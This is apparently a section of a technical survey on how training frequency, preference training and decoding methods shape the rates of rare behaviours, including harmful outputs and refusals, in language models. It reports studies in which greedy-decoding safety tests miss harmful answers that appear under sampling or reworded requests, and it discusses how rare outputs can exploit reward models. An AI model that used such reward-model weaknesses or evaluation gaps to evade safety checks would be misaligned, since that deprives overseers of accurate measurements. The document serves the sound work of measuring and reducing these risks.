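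Another form of regularisation multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Beirami and colleagues note that this exactly maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. If a rare behaviour scores $\Delta$ more than everything else, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A 1% behaviour reaches 2.7% when $\Delta = \beta$ and about 60% when $\Delta = 5\beta$, so a rare behaviour with an extremely high score can dominate the outputs.

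Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so how far the top score exceeds the others has no effect. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more resistant to exploitation of the reward model. They also show that best-of-n is itself a regularised solution if one replaces the reward with, roughly, the logarithm of an output's rank $F(s)$ and sets $\beta$ to $1/(n-1)$, so regularisation weakens as $n$ increases.

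Gui and colleagues describe two related methods, InferenceTimePessimism and Best-of-Tails. InferenceTimePessimism uses a more pessimistic rule than picking the highest score, designed so that increasing $n$ does no harm. Best-of-Tails estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects based on that estimate. It needs no examples with known correct answers, but a heavy tail alone does not show whether the outputs in it are good or bad.

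### When best-of-n is mode-seeking

Best-of-n with a reward model favours outputs with high scores, which are not always the most probable ones, so it is not mode-seeking in general. If all outputs have the same score, it returns each one exactly as often as the model samples it. As $n$ grows, it approaches the highest-scoring output that the model can produce, which may be very improbable.

Best-of-n selection is mode-seeking if the score is the model's own log-probability, since the highest-scoring output is then the mode. With a reward model, it acts like a mode-seeking method for a particular behaviour if the common alternative scores higher, as it may if the reward model has learned from preference data to favour typical answers. In that case, best-of-n can suppress a rare behaviour more strongly than majority voting does. With five samples, a majority vote lowers a rate of $10^{-2}$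 to about $10^{-5}$, while best-of-five lowers it to $10^{-10}$ if the rare behaviour always scores lowest.

Sessa and colleagues also use the term "mode-seeking", but for a way of training a model to imitate best-of-n. The objective concentrates the trained model on outputs that best-of-n often returns, which may have been rare in the reference model.

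## How training frequency carries through to outputs

The calculations so far start from a behaviour's sampled rate. Developers who prepare training data control only the training rate, so to predict what users see, they also need to know how closely the sampled rate follows it. An experiment that counts only decoded outputs can't separate the model's errors from the effect of decoding.

### Replacing words at known rates

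Ott and colleagues, who traced bad beam search translations to copied sentences, also tested how the training frequency of single words carries through to outputs. They chose 10 words in a translation model's training data and replaced each occurrence with one of two variants, controlling how often each variant appeared. For example, if they set the first variant's rate to 30%, the second replaced the word in the other 70% of cases. They then trained a new model on the altered data and counted the variants in its outputs.

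In samples from the model, the first variant appeared at close to its training rate at every setting. With beam search, it appeared less often than in the training data when its training rate was one half or below, and more often when that rate was higher. The model had therefore learned the frequencies well, and beam search distorted them.

Beam search favoured the common variant here, whereas it had earlier favoured the rare copied sentences. Each variant was a single word, so the common one's probability was not split among many wordings. At a rate of exactly one half, the two variants were equally common, so the shortfall probably came from small differences in what the model had learned about the two words.

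A similar match can occur for whole sentences. The English–French training data contained "(The President cut off the speaker)" almost 800 times, with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for those translations closely followed their frequencies in the data. Few prompts occur nearly that often, so this is a favourable case.

### Removing half of the bad examples

If a model produces bad outputs at the same rate as bad examples appear in its training data, removing half of those examples halves the odds of a bad output. A rate of 2% falls to about 1%, but a rate of 60% falls only to 43%, because removing examples also makes the data set smaller.

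The table assumes that the behaviour depends on one choice between two options and has the same rate on every prompt.

| Method | 2% bad, before | After removal | 60% bad, before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at $T = 1$ | 2% | 1.0% | 60% | 42.9% |
| Sampling at $T = 0.5$ | 0.042% | 0.010% | 69.2% | 36.0% |
| Majority vote, $n = 5$ | 0.0078% | 0.0010% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
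| Best-of-16, bad outputs always score highest | 27.6% | 15.0% | almost 100% | 99.99% |

When the behaviour is rare, the filter cuts its decoded rate to about half its previous value with plain sampling, a quarter at $T = 0.5$ and an eighth with a five-sample vote. If the behaviour starts at 2%, the filter changes nothing under greedy decoding, so a developer who tested it that way could wrongly conclude that it had no effect. If the behaviour starts at 60%, the filter eliminates it under greedy decoding but barely changes its rate under best-of-16.

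### Correct and incorrect solutions

Models do not always reproduce the training rate. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. In one condition the errors were coherent: one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$, applied to every problem of a type. Krestnikov then compared the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

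The table gives results for a model with 3.5 million parameters. For comparison, the last column shows how a temperature of 0.5 would change a two-way choice in which the correct solution's probability equals its training share.

| Correct share of training data | Pairs in which the correct solution was more likely | Two-way choice at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% | 50% |
| 40% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
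| 30% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 5.9% |

Comparing likelihoods acts like mode-seeking decoding because it records which solution is more likely but not by how much. If the model gave the correct solution a probability of 40% on every problem, the false one would always be more likely, and the figure in the second column would be 0%. The actual figure is 27.8% because the model's probabilities varied between problems and sometimes favoured the correct solution. Its resemblance to the result for a temperature of 0.5 is a coincidence, since the figure depends on how much those probabilities varied.

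These percentages are therefore not sampled rates. For the equal mixture, Krestnikov also measured how the model split its probability between the two solutions. The correct solution received 47.3%, or 49.3% when both solutions had the same length, so coherent errors roughly kept their training rate. For the unequal mixtures of coherent errors, Krestnikov reports only the pairwise comparison.

Errors that varied unpredictably from problem to problem gave a different result. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on one correct solution and one, two or four random errors per problem. To measure the correct solution's share of the probability, he added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce, about eight per problem on average.

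| Errors per correct solution | Correct share of training data | Correct share of probability | Pairs in which the correct solution was more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

In the last row, the model raised the correct solution's share from 20% to 36.1%, or to 31.4% on problems where all the solutions had the same length. The correct solution came out ahead in 76.3% of pairwise comparisons because the wrong solutions split the remaining probability. If eight wrong solutions shared 64% equally, each would have 8%.

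Dividing the probability also had an effect by itself. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the correct solution's win rate in comparisons rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov first treated the jump as evidence about why models favour correct answers, but withdrew that argument in the revised version of the paper.

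Greedy decoding also produced more correct answers when the training errors varied. When half of the training solutions were correct, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, compared with 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Random errors divide probability among different wrong answers, which may explain part of this gap, but the models trained with them may also have learned the mathematics better.

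The predictability of the errors still affected the sampled rate in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At the largest size, with half of the training solutions correct, the correct solution received 56.6% of the probability when the errors were unpredictable and 49.3% when they followed one rule. It received 43.7% when the error depended on a digit in the problem that the model could learn to use, though weaker arithmetic may account for some of that drop. A consistent fault in training data may therefore keep its frequency better than scattered mistakes do. However, the evidence comes from formal mathematics, and one consistent error rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, did lose probability.

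### Variety in training text and in outputs

Researchers can also compare general language models with their training data when that data is public. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training text of three model families and compared the next two to four tokens in that text with the models' continuations. They used text embeddings, which represent similar texts by similar lists of numbers, to estimate the effective number of distinguishable continuations beyond the variety already in the prefixes.

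| Model family | Training text | Plain sampling | Top-p, 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

For OLMo, the gap between training text and outputs was 41.3 with plain sampling, 51.3 with top-p and 119.7 with greedy decoding. About a third of the greedy gap was therefore present with plain sampling, and greedy decoding added the rest. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, about a quarter of the greedy gap was present with plain sampling.

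The gap also appeared in longer texts but shrank with a longer prefix, which leaves fewer plausible continuations. With a 32-token prefix and a 64-token continuation, OLMo's score was 585.2 for training text, 564.2 for plain sampling and 546.9 for greedy decoding.

A loss of variety does not show which behaviours became rarer. A model could use fewer adjectives than its training text and still refuse requests at the same rate.

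Sampled outputs can also be too varied. Ott and colleagues collected 10 extra human translations for each of 500 sentences and calculated the BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording, between pairs of translations of the same sentence. Human translations into French scored 44.5 against one another, while samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. This does not necessarily contradict Wu and Farnia's result, because Wu and Farnia measured similarity differently and compared continuations of many prefixes. A model could spread its probability over unusual wordings while expressing a narrower range of meanings.

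Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found errors in both directions in instruction-tuned models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt would agree. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, their ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

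A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. For programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of programs instead of requiring exact matches, and found that two models were too varied and two were too narrow.

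Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. A small amount of this training on human survey responses could make the match worse. Qwen3.5-2B's median ratio on the US General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it fell again. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all the median ratios were within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved all four models closer to the human level, some from above and others from below.

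The ratio is a poor check on rare behaviours. If a model should give one of two answers 1% of the time but gives it 0.1% of the time, $R$ rises by less than 2%, to 1.018. Skobelev and colleagues also report total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's rate and the human rate for any set of answers. After fine-tuning on all the survey data, the median distance was between 0.057 and 0.109. So on a typical question, the model's rate for any answer was within about 6 to 11 percentage points of the human rate. This range is much less informative for an answer that 1% of people give than for one that 40% give.

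### Errors at very low frequency

Rare outputs are harder to check because nobody knows their true probabilities in a natural language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by treating one language model as the language itself. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled a million sequences from it at a temperature of 0.85. They then trained new models on those samples. Because they could calculate the exact probability of any sequence under the original model, they could measure each new model's error:

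$$\text{error}(y) = \log P_{\text{new}}(y) - \log P_{\text{original}}(y)$$

On 500,000 further samples, the new models usually underestimated the probability of sequences, with larger errors for rarer ones. The medium-sized GPT-2's error fell to almost zero after about five passes through the data for sequences in the training set, but not for unseen sequences. More training data reduced the underestimation without eliminating it, and it also appeared in models that LeBrun and colleagues had first pretrained on other text.

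Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error over samples from the original model is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and so is below zero for any imperfect model. The more informative results are that the error grew with rarity and that the new models gave too much probability to ill-formed sequences rather than to the most common sequences. LeBrun and colleagues made the ill-formed sequences by altering normal ones. This result fits Hewitt and colleagues' explanation of truncation, in which training spreads a little probability over implausible tokens.

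A model can underestimate the probability of individual texts and still produce a behaviour at the right rate. Suppose a behaviour has two wordings, each with a true probability of 0.5%, and the model gives them 0.9% and 0.1%. The behaviour's total rate is still 1%, but the average log error is −0.51, which looks like an underestimate of about 40%. This happened with the copied translations, where near-copies made up for the missing exact copies.

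Ott and colleagues found that the frequencies of single words in samples roughly matched those in the training data, except for extremely rare words. They also compared beam search outputs with human translations in two data sets, and found that the outputs used the rarest group of words less often. The shortfall was nearly 1.5% in the smaller data set, where the median word in this group occurred 12 times, and 0.4% in the other, which was about 100 times larger and had a median of 2,552 occurrences. These figures combine the model's errors with the effect of beam search, and the two data sets involved different languages, but the comparison suggests that the number of examples matters as well as the rate. A behaviour with a training rate of 0.1% has 10 examples in a data set of 10,000 but 10,000 in a data set of 10 million.

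### From words to behaviours

None of the experiments described here directly tests the full sequence from training rate to sampled rate to decoded output. To do so, researchers would fine-tune copies of an aligned model on data in which one behaviour, such as refusing, has a training rate of 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 60%. They would then estimate each copy's sampled rate and apply several decoding methods to the same prompts. Skobelev and colleagues come closest, because they fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, but they varied the amount of data instead of the rate of a behaviour and did not compare decoding methods.

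The word-replacement results may not carry over to such a model. Ott and colleagues chose the variants at random, so which one appeared did not depend on the sentence. Refusals in real data depend heavily on the prompt. If 10% of the examples are refusals and all of them are responses to questions about weapons, a model that learns this pattern will refuse nearly all such questions and almost no others. Greedy decoding would then leave the average refusal rate near 10%.

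Each variant was also a single word, while a refusal or a piece of harmful advice can take many forms. The experiment therefore cannot show whether beam search would suppress these behaviours, as it did the rarer word, or amplify them, as it did the copied sentences. The model tested had no preference training, unlike most aligned models.

Measuring the lowest rates would also take many samples. If a behaviour appeared in 0.1% of outputs at a temperature of 1, 100,000 samples would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same number of samples would probably contain none if the behaviour depended on one choice between two tokens. Researchers could calculate the rate for such a simple choice from the token probabilities without sampling, but no single probability gives the rate of a behaviour that can be worded in thousands of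 ways.

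## What preference training does to rare behaviours

Preference training changes a behaviour's sampled rate before any decoding method acts on it. Suppose a behaviour depends on a choice between two tokens, and training lowers its rate from 5% to 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 then reduces the rate to about 0.01%. The same temperature would have reduced the reference model's rate from 5% to 0.28%.

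### The formula for preference training

Most analyses treat preference training as maximising the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ has the exponential form already described under regularised selection:

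$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P^*)$. Training cannot change the first part, and the second reaches its highest value, zero, when $\pi$ equals $P^*$.

$Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two outputs. So if two behaviours have equal reward and their odds are 9 to 1 in the reference model, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. If one behaviour's reward is higher by $d$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$.

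The table starts from a behaviour with a 10% rate in the reference model. We assume the behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens, so that temperature and greedy decoding act directly on its rate after training.

| Reward advantage of the rarer behaviour | Sampled rate after training | $T = 0.5$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2\beta$ | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| $2\beta$ | 45% | 40% | 0% |
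| $3\beta$ | 69% | 83% | 100% |

### Rare harmful behaviours

The exponential is never zero, so this kind of training makes a harmful output rarer without eliminating it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does. If a harmful behaviour has a rate of 1% and always scores $5\beta$ below everything else, training lowers the rate to about 1 in 15,000.

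Outputs that show the same behaviour can receive different rewards. In that case, training multiplies the behaviour's odds by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid B]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } B]}$$

Suppose the reward model detects 90% of the harmful outputs and scores them $5\beta$ below ordinary answers, but scores the other 10% the same as ordinary answers. The harmful rate then falls from 1% to about 0.11%. Scoring the detected outputs even lower could not bring the rate below 0.1%.

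The reward model fails to detect about 94% of the harmful outputs that remain after preference training. It gives most of the remaining harmful outputs the same score as ordinary answers, so best-of-n selection with the same reward model would remove few of them. A scorer that misses different kinds of harmful output could remove more.

### Small differences in reward

Acceptable behaviours can also become rarer if raters slightly prefer an alternative. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is about 0.2. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, training raises A's share to 55% when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.05. A weak penalty can therefore make B rare even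 though 45% of raters prefer it.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself often causes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs. With $\beta = 0.001$, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by about 22,000. They also point out that when two good answers have equal rewards, lowering $\beta$ never makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other, because their odds stay the same as in the reference model.

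Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives a bonus to good outputs that are rare in the reference model. If one good output is nine times as likely as another in the reference model, the rarer one needs an extra reward of $\beta \log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$, to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But if the reward model scored a rare harmful output as good, the method would make that output as likely as the common good answers.

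The formula describes the end point of training, and some reinforcement learning uses no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which favours rarer outcomes.

A small example shows how equally good answers can drift apart. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each of three outputs: a common correct answer (45%), a rare correct answer (5%) and a wrong answer (50%). Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Each training step changes an output's score in proportion to

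$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. The common correct answer gains nine times as much as the rare one on the first step, simply because the model produces it more often. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the two correct answers have grown from 9 to 1 to roughly 80 to 1. With a penalty and enough training, they would return to 9 to 1.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, prove that if the reference model matches human answers exactly, preference training preserves the match only when every answer people give has the same reward. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human answers from two online forums, with more or less weight on the answers readers had voted for. Stronger weighting in either direction made unseen human answers less probable than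 equal weighting did. Assigning the same weights at random lowered the probability at least as much. The test measured the probability of whole answers, so it does not show which behaviours became rarer.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters systematically favour familiar text. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for being probable under the reference model:

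$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + a \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally useful and $a/\beta = 1$, training squares the odds between them, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on a choice between two tokens, but training changes the model's parameters, so the distribution stays narrower even when a user samples at temperature 1.

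The exponent applies to whole outputs, so typicality bias can favour a less common behaviour. In the ten-split beam search example, squaring the probabilities of whole outputs raised the rare behaviour's rate from 10% to about 93%, because it had only one wording while the common behaviour had many. Typicality bias could therefore make a stock refusal or a standard disclaimer more common, even if most of the reference model's answers contain neither.

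To estimate $a$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model (one with pretraining only) was also rated more helpful. They estimated $a$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference between its probability and the other answer's was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

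These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists in this data set, but they do not show how much it sharpens the outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, whereas their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which makes a large difference for long answers. If $a = 0.57$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both answers have 200 tokens, the formula as written raises probabilities to the power 6.7 and turns odds of 9 to 1 into more than 2 million to 1. If raters instead respond to the average per token, the exponent is about 1.03 and the odds become 9.6 to 1.

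Equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. If the more probable answers tend to be clearer, and therefore more helpful, part of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

Zhang and colleagues then checked four more preference data sets with five base models. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one data set.

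### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. A model that always gives the same joke when asked for one may give a varied list in response to this prompt. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. The user can also ask only for answers with a stated probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety.

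On one question, which asked for the name of a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining data set. Directly prompted models mostly answered California or Texas. Asking for probabilities costs more per request, and it sometimes lowered the quality of smaller models' answers.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

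### Where models lose diversity

Typicality bias in preference data cannot explain the diversity a model loses before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, using the average difference in meaning between poems for the same prompt. The score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. About 70% of the total loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% after both stages.

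*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks. Two series, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

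| Series | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to the fine-tuning data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. DPO removed little diversity from Think because little was left, but it removed a good deal from Instruct.

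The comparison suggests that data matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its figure of −38 reflects a partial recovery. The two series also ended with similar diversity. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less accurate. It solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Some lost diversity consists of mistakes that training is supposed to remove, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, which means training had mainly narrowed the range of correct answers. On mathematics problems, 57% to 64% remained. On two programming tests, 38% and less than 10% remained, so the loss there came mainly from removing errors.

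This narrowing also changes how much a decoding method can achieve. A majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, so their figures reflect both training and decoding. Like other diversity scores, the figures do not show which behaviours became rarer.

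### Random choices and default views

Researchers can measure how often a model gives each answer when a task has a short list of possible answers. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked versions of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B for random choices, such as a digit or the roll of a die. They used 15 tasks and introduced each request in 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal phrasing.

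The base models' most common answers depended heavily on the prompt's wording. After supervised fine-tuning, all 100 wordings produced nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the base model had given for a single wording. The later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, concentrated probability on that distribution's most common answers. The total probability of those answers ended at about 1.43 times its base-model level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. For random integers from 1 to 500, however, the share of the leading answers fell.

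Samanta and colleagues chose the matching base distribution by searching all 100 for the closest, so some resemblance was likely. The agreement between wordings does not depend on that search, and it also changes what greedy decoding does. With a base model, different wordings could lead to different digits, so a rare digit could still appear for some wordings. Once the same digit is most likely under every wording, greedy decoding returns that digit whichever wording is used.

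Training can make a model's opinions one-sided in the same way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They trained 12 versions of each model, one for each side of six cultural values. After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even when they had initially leaned the other way. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 also shifted the models' defaults towards the trained side.

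The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly asked for it, so an acceptable view can become rare even for users who request it. The decline was larger when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that identification task restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the new default.

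These experiments used deliberately one-sided data and do not represent how commercial models are trained. Dierking and colleagues also tested a way to stop one view from dominating a model's default answers. The developer sets a target share for each view, and training maximises the reward while keeping the model's answers close to those shares. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists other methods with a similar aim, including one that keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data.

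### Rare acceptable answers after decoding

Training and decoding can each lower the rate of the same rare answer, one after the other. Suppose two equally useful answers differ in a single token and have odds of 9 to 1 in the reference model. Typicality bias with $a/\beta = 1$ raises the odds to 81 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 then raises them to 6,561 to 1. The rarer answer's rate falls from 10% to 1.2% and then to 0.015%.

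Drawing more samples can help less after training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 55% of the time, and training changes these rates to 0% and 90%. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but the average chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts falls from 78% to 50% because the model no longer solves the first problem.

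Majority voting and best-of-n can return only answers the model has sampled. In the example with two equally useful answers, 16 samples from the reference model include the rarer one 81% of the time. After training, 16 samples from the model include it 18% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 0.2%.

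## Harmful outputs and refusals under different decoding methods

Most studies of harmful outputs and refusals compare greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures up to 2. They test open-weight models, whose decoding settings researchers can control, mainly on prompts that an aligned model should refuse. None of the studies described here applied beam search or majority voting to refusals.

### One greedy output and 10,000 samples

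Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five aligned open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests contained no tricks for getting past a model's safety training. For each request, they generated one greedy output and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A judge model scored every output from 0 to 1, and they counted outputs scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

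| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, at least 72% of the requests looked safe under greedy decoding even though the model sometimes answered them harmfully when sampled.

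The two columns compare whether one output is harmful with whether any of 10,000 is. They show that rare harm exists, but not how much more often a single sample is harmful than a greedy output. Two invented models illustrate this. Model A gives harmful answers 60% of the time on 2% of requests and 0.1% of the time on another 72%. Model B gives them 60% of the time on 2% of requests, 40% of the time on 6% and 0.05% of the time on 66%. Neither model gives harmful answers to the remaining requests, and a greedy output is harmful whenever more than half of the samples are.

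| | Model A | Model B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful greedy output | 2% | 2% | 1.6% |
| At least one harmful output in 100 samples | 8.9% | 11.2% | 11% |
| At least one harmful output in 10,000 samples | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Average harm rate per sample | 1.3% | 3.6% | not reported |

Both invented models roughly match Llama's results, including the 11% that Angell and colleagues found in a separate test on 100 of the requests. Compared with the same model's greedy output, a sample from model A is less likely to be harmful, and a sample from model B is almost twice as likely to be. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether sampling makes a harmful output from Llama more or less likely than greedy decoding does.

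Angell and colleagues give estimated rates per output for two of the requests. One asks how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and the other asks how to spread xenophobic attitudes. They also had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and the table includes the one with the highest estimated rate.

| Model | First request | Its most harmful rewording | Second request | Its most harmful rewording |
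|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.15% | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.14% | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 estimates is probably somewhat too high, because random error affects which estimate is highest. But direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests as written and to 61% in their most harmful rewording. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate when other users word the same request differently.

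Errors by the judge matter much more with 10,000 samples than with one. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs would make 63% of requests appear to have at least one harmful output, even if the model never produced any. On Olmo's outputs, such errors can be no more common than about 1 in 50,000, because that rate alone would produce Olmo's 17.9% result. The judge could make more mistakes on another model's outputs. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models are fallible.

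The greedy results rest on very few cases: five requests each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three for Phi-4 and one for Olmo. For five out of 313, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on similar requests is about 0.5% to 3.7%, so greedy decoding hardly distinguishes these four models. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out that common safety data sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and urge researchers to report the resulting uncertainty.

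### Changes between refusal and compliance

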